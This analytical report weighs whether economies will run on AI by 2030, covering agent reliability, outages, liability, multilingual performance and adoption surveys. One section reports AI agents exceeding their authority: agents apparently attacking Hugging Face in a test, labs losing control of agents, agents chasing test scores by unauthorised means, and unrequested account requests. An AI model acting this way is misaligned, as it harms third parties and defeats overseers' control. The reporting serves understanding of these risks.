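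They also show how quickly a regulator can take some of that freedom back. In November, according to the newsletter summary in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026), California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway service across the United States. The cars could still operate on other roads. Construction zones are a typical exception because they are a small part of all driving, and a car has to recognise one before it can slow down or ask for help.

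Delta Air Lines needed another kind of fallback when the automated system that calculates each aircraft's weight and balance had a problem on 22 November. Delta used what it called "manual workarounds", and flights to and from Atlanta were delayed but left safely (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). The system is conventional automation, so the incident does not prove what AI agents can do. But the workarounds were possible only because Delta still had people who knew how to do the calculation. If a company leaves an agent to handle every ordinary case for several years, its staff may no longer be able to take over.

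Independent accounts of office processes that run this way are hard to find. Companies that sell agents publish many success stories but rarely report how many cases staff had to reopen. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) lists the data a proper study would need, including which tasks firms delegate to AI, what its errors cost and how often people override it. No such data exist worldwide.

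IBM stands to gain from automation, but its forecast is fairly restrained. IBM's *AI transforms how work gets done* expects that by 2030 companies will have automated significant parts of their operations, or at least could do so, and that old systems will remain hard to replace. Even in the data systems it calls fully autonomous, IBM expects people to clarify the goals and approve any action that changes a system's state. If so, agents would investigate and prepare the work by themselves, but a person would have to release every payment. That falls short of even the weak reading of "run operations", in which AI handles most cases from start to finish.

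### When agents went beyond their instructions

Agents can fail to finish a job, but they can also do things nobody authorised, as several laboratories found in 2026. The best-known case began in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to allegations summarised in TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

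NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. It also reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. California alleges that OpenAI told the state's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company has disclosed publicly.

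Most of these incidents happened in tests, and an agent told to probe computer security is a poor model for one that sends invoices. But METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, concluded that it seemed to come mainly from the agents' efforts to understand how the test scored them. They were pursuing a goal related to their task by means that nobody had allowed. An invoicing agent told to clear a backlog could do the same on a small scale by approving claims it should have questioned. Ordinary products have had problems too. Linford's newsletter mentions that xAI's Grok Bot made 31 account requests that nobody had asked for.

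The earlier arithmetic doesn't account well for this sort of failure. When one clerk misreads a form, the clerk at the next desk probably doesn't make the same mistake at the same moment, but a thousand copies of one model can. AI may make no more errors than people on average, but its worst day could be far worse.

The laboratories responded by pausing some of their work. In August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, after an agent in training again exceeded its limits, OpenAI announced a wider pause of training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters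 reported the same month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

By 18 November OpenAI had announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Such a short interruption suggests that the company either found a remedy quickly or came under commercial pressure to continue, and outsiders have little evidence to tell which. The pauses also matter to businesses, because if a developer had to withdraw a released model for the same reason, every unattended process running on it would stop.

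### The outages of November 2026

Technical failures in November showed how AI can strain operations that people still control. Microsoft's email and meeting services went down for hours on 12 November. The next day, a router failure led to a nationwide halt in departures, affecting about a million air passengers. On 16 November, a disruption at JPMorgan Chase spread to other banks.

*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes experts who think rushed security fixes probably caused the outages. AI has made weaknesses in software easier to find. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 of them in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells autonomous security testing, said emergency fixes now go into core systems within hours, often without full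 testing.

Official statements only partly support the claim that hurried repairs caused the outages. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said companies' repairs were at times causing short-term disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, saw no sign that the outages were related, and the chief national bank regulator called the JPMorgan failure an isolated incident. Microsoft blamed its outage on a months-old glitch combined with other factors. According to Linford's summary, bank executives and the National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed repairs had caused outages. Hurried repairs plausibly caused several of the failures, but nobody has published evidence that establishes this for each one.

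The problem resembles the one in code review. AI increases the number of known faults faster than people can test the repairs. One answer is to let AI test and install the repairs too, but ITBench suggests it isn't ready to do that unattended. Another is to repair fewer faults. Vicens and Anand cite figures for 2026 of 100,000 publicly disclosed weaknesses, of which attackers are known to have used 1,363, about one in 73. Most repairs could therefore safely wait for a proper test, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

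### Liability and insurance

When a person approves each payment, it is usually clear who made a mistake. If an agent pays the wrong account overnight, the company that used it, the company that built it and the supplier that connected it to the bank may all blame one another.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, becoming the first state to do so over the cyberattacks. The state accuses the company of breaking consumer protection law by misleading people about its safety testing, and of creating a public nuisance, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. It wants money and a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Other states are also investigating, and a coalition of them had demanded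 answers by August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their agents during testing. But the case is about a developer's experiments, so it will do little to settle who pays when a hospital's scheduling agent cancels the wrong operation. Rules for particular industries may matter more. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that the US regulator of national banks published a framework in November for supervising how banks use AI. By contrast, the agreement on responsible development that large AI companies signed at the White House is not binding.

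Insurance could let companies accept risks they can't remove, but copies of one model are hard to insure because they can all fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the average is still ten a year, but the insurer would face 1,000 claims in about one year in 100 and none in the others. It would need to hold far more money for the same average loss. It would also have to set a price with almost no record of past claims.

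### A passing problem or a lasting limit

All of this could be an engineering problem that developers will solve within a few years. Agents' results on real freelance projects rose sixfold in less than a year, and even the slowest projection in the table of horizons has agents reaching 99% success on long tasks by 2032. Their most damaging weaknesses, such as failing to check their work or ask for help, look like habits that training could change. Companies can also limit the damage from any remaining mistakes by restricting what an agent can do, for instance by capping its payments at an amount they have decided they can afford to lose.

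The other reading is that institutions will keep withholding autonomy however good the models become, because they also need proof that serious errors are rare enough. If an agent has handled *n* cases without a serious error, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. A help desk with 2,000 cases a day can show that the rate is below one in 10,000 after 15 days without a serious error, but it would need 41 years without one to show that the rate is below one in ten million. Companies could shorten that time by pooling their records, but developers replace their models every few months, and a good record for one version is only partial evidence about the next.

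Regulators also have to consider the harm agents could cause by doing their jobs well, a danger that would grow as agents became more reliable. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, warned in November that AI agents could move customers' money between banks so fast that a bank run would unfold in minutes, before anyone could intervene.

The right reading probably depends on the process. In invoicing or at a help desk, mistakes are frequent enough to measure and cheap enough to fix, so a company can find out within weeks whether an agent is good enough and take back the cases it handles badly. The weak reading on operations therefore has a good chance of coming true by 2030, although the OSWorld results show that agents still need to improve a lot at untidy work. A telephone network or a benefits office could run for months without a serious failure, and that still would not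 show that it is safe to leave with nobody on shift. Its operators would have to begin trials very soon to have a convincing record by 2030, and a regulator would have to allow them.

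## How well AI works across languages

A benefits office has to serve everyone who qualifies, including people who don't speak the country's main language. If its AI agent works well only in English, the office still needs staff to serve everyone else, and AI is infrastructure for only part of the population. *Why AI Performance Varies Across Languages*, a personal essay, puts the number of English speakers at 1.52 billion, less than a fifth of humanity. Whether whole economies will run on AI therefore depends partly on how well it works in other languages.

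A low-resource language has little digital text or speech, but it can have many speakers. Tamil and Telugu each have tens of millions, yet *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents in 23 languages, classes both as low-resource. Both are also among the fifty most widely spoken languages, so even the weak reading of the language claim requires AI to do well in some low-resource languages.

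### Why models do better in some languages

The main reason is how much text in each language a model learns from. About 93% of the training text for GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends, was in English, according to the blog post *Checking in on multilingual large language models*. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) reports on tests in 64 African languages and attributes the gaps between the languages to uneven amounts of data.

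A model can partly make up for a shortage of training data in one language with what it has learned from a related language. Spanish and Portuguese share much of their grammar and vocabulary, so training on one helps with the other. Basque benefits less because it has no living relatives.

How a model splits up text also affects how well it works in different languages. Before the model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokeniser by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common English words end up as one token each, but Burmese and Khmer words are rare in the sample, so they stay split into several tokens. Each character in those scripts also starts as three bytes.

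Kuang and colleagues compared token counts across languages for the fixed part of a task (the instructions, tool descriptions and user's first message). Text that takes 1,000 tokens in English would take about 2,510 in the average low-resource language with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and about 1,890 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In high-resource languages other than English, it would take between 1,140 and 1,310, depending on the model.

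Developers usually charge by the token, and models write one token at a time, so the same service costs more and responds more slowly in Khmer than in English. Over whole tasks, agents read 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens in low-resource languages as in English and wrote 1.2 to 1.7 times as many, with about the same number of conversation turns. A country whose people speak such a language would need more chips to give them the same service. That makes it harder to meet Frischmann's first condition for infrastructure, that users don't get in each other's way.

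Extra tokens can also push an agent past the number of tokens its model can hold at once. *OmnilingualGAIA2*, a Meta study by Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), found that some downloadable models hit this limit in up to 44% of attempts in Hindi and 34% in Japanese. The researchers had to score those attempts again with a larger limit.

### Translation between widely spoken languages

The OECD's statement that AI has reached human parity in translation relies on a study of how well programs score translations, not how well they produce them. Hobbs and colleagues cite *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025), which compared scoring programs with human raters. The programs often ranked level with the raters or above them, but Proietti and colleagues consider it premature to claim parity even in scoring.

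Better evidence comes from the yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation. Experienced annotators mark errors the same way in each system's output and in a professional human translation, which they don't assume is correct. In the rankings collected in *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

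| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|
| English to German (two human versions) | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

A system that wins this contest has beaten one commissioned human translation, which may not be very good. The annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair and year. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also found that machine translations had become more accurate than the human ones but were still clearly less fluent, which would matter much more for a novel than for a tax form.

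Earlier claims of parity with human translators are a reason for some caution. Microsoft announced parity for Chinese-to-English news in 2018, and contest organisers reported it for three language directions in 2019. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, repeated the 2019 comparison with more context and more proficient judges, and only the English-to-German claim survived. The 2024 results are stronger because they don't depend on how close a system comes to a human reference. Kocmi (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the organisers have since moved to harder texts and whole documents.

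### Agents that have to finish the job

Booking a train or correcting an address in a government record takes more than translation. Kuang and colleagues took 699 tasks from four existing tests, including ordering food, planning trips and following a company's rules for customers. They translated the instructions, tools and databases along with the requests, and ran each task three times. The table gives the average success rate on a single attempt.

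| Model | High-resource languages | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% |

Scores drop by 6 to 10 percentage points in the low-resource languages. Some of the drop may come from the translations into those languages, which were slightly worse and were rated for quality by an AI model rather than a person. But the first column averages English with six other languages, so comparing against it probably understates the gap with English.

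The kinds of failure also differ. In Thai and Tamil, agents more often misused a tool or got stuck in a loop, for instance by entering a search term in the wrong language. In 10% to 18% of attempts in low-resource languages, depending on the model, the user saw some text in another language, which was nearly always English in the cases Kuang and colleagues examined. A remark like "Let me check the weather now" does little harm, but a user who doesn't read English can't tell whether it was important.

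Caciolai and colleagues tested seven AI agents in English and ten other widely spoken languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Spanish, on tasks in a simulated phone with email and a calendar. All seven did worse outside English. When one success in three tries was enough, the gap ranged from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for a small Qwen model.

Claude Opus 4.7 fell further behind outside English when it had to succeed consistently. Its score was 9.1 points lower than in English when one success in three tries was enough, 14.0 points lower on a single try, and 17.5 points lower when all three tries had to succeed. It could usually do the task in Hindi or Turkish, but less reliably. An unattended service must be reliable because nobody is there to pick the best of three attempts.

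Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55% of Claude's gap to the agent's own failures, 35% to faulty translation of the tasks and 10% to mistakes by the marking program. By that estimate, the agent's own failures account for about 8 points of the 14-point gap on a single try. In one task, the user asks for calendar events whose "titles" begin with a certain word. The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles, and Claude failed every attempt in all three languages. A public service that translated each request into English and back could make similar mistakes.

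The gap between English and other languages tends to be wider for models that anyone can download and run. *LoWAgent* (2026), which tested agents on websites in five languages, found that the performance of these models dropped far more outside English than that of commercial models. This is a drawback for governments that want to run their own models to avoid depending on a foreign supplier.

### Speech

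Many people who most need a public service would rather talk than type, and some can't read. The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate,

*WER* = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the system gets wrong, leaves out and wrongly adds, and *N* is the number of words the person said.

Ewe has millions of speakers in Ghana and Togo. For *Nufo*, Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026) gathered 174 hours of Ewe recordings, the largest such collection they knew of, and trained existing speech models on them. The best model had a word error rate of 38%. If errors fell on words at random, it would transcribe a ten-word request correctly less than 1% of the time. In practice errors cluster, which leaves more requests free of them, and many are harmless. A newer or larger model would probably do better, but a benefits office could not rely on a system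 with this error rate to understand callers.

AI models can be useless in languages they were not trained on. In *Hard to Be Heard* (2026), models that had never been trained on Archi or Rutul, two endangered languages of the Caucasus, produced nearly random output. Once trained on these languages, specialised speech models matched or beat much larger general ones, so waiting for bigger general models may not be the best way to support them.

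AI is being extended to more languages faster than anyone can check how well it works in them. Meta has a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, while *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger independent comparisons, tested 52 models in 39 African languages. *LoASR-Bench* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that the latest speech models had clear limitations in languages with little training data.

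### What a translated test can hide

Most multilingual tests begin as English ones, because translating questions is cheaper than writing them. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a test in Latvian and Giriama, warns that translation carries American law and customs into other languages and leaves out regional knowledge. A model could correctly answer a question about American tenancy law in Latvian but be unable to answer one about renting a flat in Riga. The agent tests have the same weakness, since translating a test's shop into Tamil changes only the language. Translators also tend to write in the standard form of a language, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle dialect or people who mix two languages in one sentence.

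Models can score worse on tests written locally. *Challenging Multimodal LLMs with African Standardized Exams* tested models on questions from West African school exams. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered over 90% correctly in English but less than 40% in Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, where people scored above 50%. The models had to read the questions from images, which may have made them harder, and today's models are much stronger. *NILEAGI-SUB*, a set of 2,569 questions from the Swahili school curriculum, was motivated by the observation that a model can sound fluent in Swahili and still fail a secondary school exam.

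Caciolai and colleagues cite studies in which AI judges, used to mark the answers, agreed with people much less often in lower-resource languages and preferred machine-translated text to text written by a person. A developer that relied on such judges could miss the errors that local speakers would notice first.

### Whether the gap is closing

AI is improving quickly in nearly every language tested, but other languages are catching up with English slowly, if at all. From Qwen 3.7 Max to Qwen 3.8 Max, the success rate on Kuang and colleagues' tasks rose by 4.6 points in low-resource languages and 5.4 points in high-resource ones, so the gap between the two groups grew from 5.7 to 6.5 points.

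Larger models don't close the gap between English and other languages either. Caciolai and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5, and the gap grew from 8.1 points for the weakest model to 12.7 for the strongest. However, the other languages' score rose from about 55% of the English score to about 60%, because both scores were climbing from a low base.

Two comparisons suggest that languages with a reasonable amount of text are roughly one generation of models behind high-resource languages such as English, and that this delay seems to be holding steady. GPT-4 did better in nearly every language tested than GPT-3.5 had done in English. Qwen 3.8 Max succeeds almost as often in low-resource languages as its predecessor did in high-resource ones.

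Focused work on a single language can shorten the delay. *BYOL* (2026) describes extra training in Chichewa and Māori that raised scores to an average of 12% above those of strong multilingual models. Inuktitut has too little text for this, so the developers built a better translation system and let the model work in English. Extra training requires someone to gather and clean the text, and relying on translation risks mistranslation.

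### Public services that depend on language

The Philippine government is working with Google Cloud to give more than 50,000 public servants access to Google's Gemini Enterprise, and over 200,000 within 18 months, according to the Daily Tribune. Its technology department also plans to build agents that help citizens find information and use services by conversation in local languages. The access figures don't measure whether those agents will answer correctly in Cebuano or Ilocano.

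India's government launched Bhashini in 2022. It offers translation and speech tools for Indian languages that other services can build into their websites and apps. This makes it closer to infrastructure in Frischmann's sense than a single chatbot is, because people want it mainly for what they can build with it. The tools are shared, so an error in one can spread to every service that uses it.

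In either country, the useful evidence would be the share of requests the service completes correctly in each language, and how often people give up and ask a clerk. Developers and governments have acknowledged that such measurements are scarce. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, call for stronger multilingual abilities and for tests in under-represented languages, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

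### What the present rate implies for 2030

For large languages with plenty of text, such as Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, being one model generation behind English matters little on everyday tasks. Once a model does nearly all of these tasks correctly in English, its successor should do so in the other languages, and the gap disappears because English performance has almost no room left to improve. Written services in these languages will probably be about as good as English ones by 2030.

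The same reasoning is less secure for Tamil, Telugu and Burmese. In such languages, models already succeed 79% to 88% as often as they do in high-resource languages, but speech is further behind and each request costs more. The weak reading, which covers everyday tasks in the fifty most widely spoken languages, is therefore likely to come true for text but uncertain for speech.

On long tasks, the delay doesn't disappear because AI keeps improving in English. If a language stays six months behind and the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, the longest tasks AI can complete in that language will be just over half as long as in English. If the length doubles every four months, they will be only about a third as long. Faster progress would therefore make AI more useful in every language but widen the gap between languages. The strong reading requires AI to succeed about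 as often on long work in low-resource languages as in English, and at the present rate that will not happen by 2030.

General progress in AI has so far done little for languages with very little text or recorded speech, such as Archi. How well AI works in these languages in 2030 will depend mostly on whether someone pays for recordings and for native speakers to check the results. Even for Ewe, which has millions of speakers, the largest collection of recordings in 2026 had only 174 hours.

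## How fast firms and workers take up AI

Estimates of how many firms and workers use AI vary with what is counted. For the United States at the end of 2025, the figures from careful surveys were 18%, 41%, 54% and 78%.

### Why published figures differ so widely

Allen (2026) compared three surveys for the Federal Reserve in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Census Bureau asks firms of all sizes whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask individuals whether they use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks senior executives about their firms and gives more weight to firms with more employees. The table also includes a Census figure weighted the same way, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working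 paper.

| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Firms that used AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | Employees who work at such firms | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Employees at firms that use large language models | 54% |
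| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Employees at firms that have adopted any AI | 78% |

Suppose a town has 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 1,000. If the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, 18% of firms use it, but 59% of employees work at a firm that does. If only 400 of those employees use it, then 20% of the town's workers use it. American employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and account for 56% of employment.

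Allen thinks such differences in what the surveys count probably explain most of the variation, but the later Census paper suggests they explain less. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to the executives' 78%. Some of the remaining gap may come from Census respondents who don't think occasional use is worth reporting, and about one in ten say they don't know. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

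Unrepresentative samples can give much higher figures. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of 2,473 business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener than most to try new tools.

Payment records avoid the problems of self-reporting but have others. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in an index run by Ramp, which handles companies' spending, paid for AI in September 2026. The index covers Ramp's own customers, who may not be typical, so its figure could be too high for the country as a whole. It also misses customers who use only free tools or AI features built into other software.

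### The Census series and its three questions

The Census survey is the best guide to the share of American firms that use AI, because it goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and its sample closely matches the real mix of firm sizes. But Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* how the bureau has twice changed its question about AI use.

| Wording in use from | What the bureau asks about | Share answering yes |
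|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% by autumn 2025 |
| November 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% by early October 2026 |
| 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that it was formerly called AI | 24.2% |

The jump from 10% to 17% in late 2025 came from the new question. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that firms could now count AI used in marketing, administration or finance. Reported use rose most in manufacturing, by 159%, compared with 47% in professional services such as law and accounting. A factory that used AI to write advertisements but not in production would have answered no before November and yes afterwards.

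The latest wording change followed an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first results with the new wording, the share of firms saying they use it fell slightly, while "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused this rise. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small fall in the headline figure is weak evidence of a slowdown.

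An earlier dip also proved misleading. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. When Willison charted the data a year later, the share of firms with 250 or more employees using AI had risen, on the broader question, from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, it was between 21% and 24%, depending on size.

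### What the trend gives for 2030

Extending the Census series to the end of 2030 requires choosing a curve. A straight line adds the same number of percentage points each month. A logistic curve multiplies the odds (the number of firms that use AI divided by the number that don't) by the same factor each month, so growth speeds up until half the possible users have adopted AI, then slows as fewer are left.

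Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives readings on the same question of 17.3% for early November 2025 and 24.6% for late September and early October 2026. The share therefore rose by 7.3 points in 322 days. There were then 1,556 days left until the end of 2030, which is 4.83 times as long. The straight line gives

24.6 + 4.83 × 7.3 = 60%

For the logistic curve, the odds rose from 0.209 to 0.326. If they keep growing at that rate, they will reach

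0.326 × (0.326/0.209)^4.83 = 2.8

or 2.8 firms using AI for each one that doesn't, which is 74% of firms. This calculation assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. The table also shows a logistic curve that levels off at half of all firms, and repeats each calculation with rounded Census figures of 18% for November 2025 and 22% for July 2026.

| Curve | End of 2030, from readings to July 2026 | End of 2030, from readings to early October 2026 |
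|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48% | 60% |
| Logistic, all firms eventually adopt | 60% | 74% |
| Logistic, half of firms eventually adopt | 44% | 47% |

Each of these curves passes exactly through both readings, so the two readings can't show which curve is right. The fortnightly readings in between don't help much, because halfway through the period the straight line and the first logistic curve differ by only a quarter of a percentage point, and the survey's results often move by more than that between rounds. The curves separate clearly only later, too late to help a forecast made now.

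The results are also sensitive to small errors. If the October reading had been one point lower, the straight-line projection for 2030 would be 54% instead of 60%. Firms' own expectations are a useful check, but only over short periods. In a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

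The weak reading of the infrastructure claim requires that, in most OECD countries, more than half of firms with ten or more staff use AI. American firms with 10 to 49 employees use AI about as much as the average firm, so the same projections roughly apply to them. The United States would pass one half in late 2028 on the steeper logistic curve and in autumn 2029 on the straight line, but would never pass it if adoption levels off at half. The United States will more likely than not meet the threshold by 2030, but we can't conclude the same about other countries from these figures.

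None of the curves measures dependence on AI. A firm where one manager used a chatbot to draft an advertisement counts the same as a firm whose call centre would close without AI. Adoption could therefore reach three-quarters of firms in 2030 even if those firms could manage without AI for a week, or stay below half even if banking and telecommunications could no longer operate without it.

### How deeply firms and workers use it

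Most people who use AI at work don't use it every day. In the Real-Time Population Survey for November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job and 35% had used it in the previous week, but only 12% used it daily. All three figures had grown by about a third in a year, which suggests that people kept using AI after trying it, but daily users remained about the same share of all users.

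Executives use AI lightly too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI and that more than two-thirds of executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even among the business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

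*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines usage records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations. The amount of text the product generated, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output for firms that had already adopted it by June 2025 grew nearly fourfold, which accounts for almost half of the total increase. New customers account for the rest. A survey that only counts adopters would miss the growth among existing customers.

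Tokens are an imperfect measure of use because output also rises when the model gives longer answers to the same questions. In the same records, employees early in their careers sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing staff sent more than executives. Writing, communication and pulling together information were the most common uses, though people also used AI for planning, finance and legal work. The American public companies that adopted AI were larger than those that didn't, and spent more on research and on overheads such as sales and administration. This fits the J-curve theory that firms need other investments before they benefit from a new technology.

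Nearly all of this activity was in ChatGPT rather than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so most of it was people asking for help with their own work, not AI running a process. All five researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors. The records don't cover workers' use of personal accounts or other companies' models.

Firms seem to delegate more to AI when they build it into their own software. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorted Anthropic's records of Claude use into "automation", where the user hands over a task, and "augmentation", where the user learns from Claude or works through a task with it. Automation made up 77% of business use through Anthropic's API, which lets a company's programs send requests to Claude, and about half of use on Claude.ai, where people type their requests.

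Some of that difference arises because a program that sends a request can't easily hold a conversation about it. The figure also describes each exchange with Claude, not the whole job, so a person may still check the result before the company uses it. The stronger evidence of growing trust comes from Claude.ai, where the share of conversations in which people gave Claude a complete task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. Those records end in August 2025, before many companies had begun using agents.

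Appel and colleagues also suggest why some firms delegate little to AI. A model needs the right background information for a complex task, and in many companies that information is scattered across old systems or has never been written down. Organising it takes time and money, however good the model is.

In an August 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit was also flat, at 37%.

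Large companies are moving beyond trials, but "scaling" can mean anything from one department to an entire business. About a third of respondents also said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build it with coding agents instead. These in-house programs may be part of the new software that studies of app stores don't count.

### Differences between countries

Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%.

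Appel and colleagues compared Claude use across countries by dividing each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age population. A country that used Claude in proportion to its working-age population would score 1. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57 and South Korea 3.73, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, a working-age Israeli therefore used Claude about 35 times as much as a working-age Nigerian. The index covers only one company's product, so it is a poor measure of total AI use in countries where people prefer another model.

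People in poorer countries also used Claude for a narrower range of work. Over half of use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. After adjusting for the mix of tasks, Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with little use were more likely to hand whole tasks to Claude, while those in countries with heavy use more often worked on them with it. A high rate of delegation is therefore not a reliable sign that a country's economy depends on AI.

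The gap matters a great deal for the broader forecast that whole economies will run on AI, because most people live outside OECD countries, but it matters less for the weak reading of the infrastructure claim, which covers only those countries.

### AI compared with electricity, the computer and the internet

AI has spread quickly by historical standards, but the measured speed depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from what they consider each technology's first usable product. For AI, that is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019.

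| Technology | Year 0 | What the share measures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1896, power line from Niagara Falls | Factory power supplied by electric motors | 10% in year 8 |
| Personal computer | 1977, first mass-market models | Workers who use a computer at work | 25% in year 7, 46% in year 16 |
| Internet | 1995, commercial opening | Workers who use the internet at work | 26% in year 5, 42% in year 6 |
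| Generative AI | 2019, GPT-2 | Workers who use it for their job | 33% in year 5, 45% in year 7 |

With GPT-2 as the starting point for AI, AI has spread among workers about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as the computer. That is an odd starting point, though, because hardly anyone could have used GPT-2 for work. Esposito and Zhang also date each technology's arrival on the mass market, as 1981 for the computer, with the IBM PC, and November 2022 for AI, with ChatGPT. Counting from those dates, AI reached 45% of workers in about three and a half years, while the computer took 12 years to reach 46%.

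The choice of start date matters even more for electricity. Motors reached 10% eight years after Niagara, but 22 years after Edison first sold power. Someone can make AI look ordinary by choosing an early start date for AI and a late one for electricity, or make it look unprecedented by doing the reverse.

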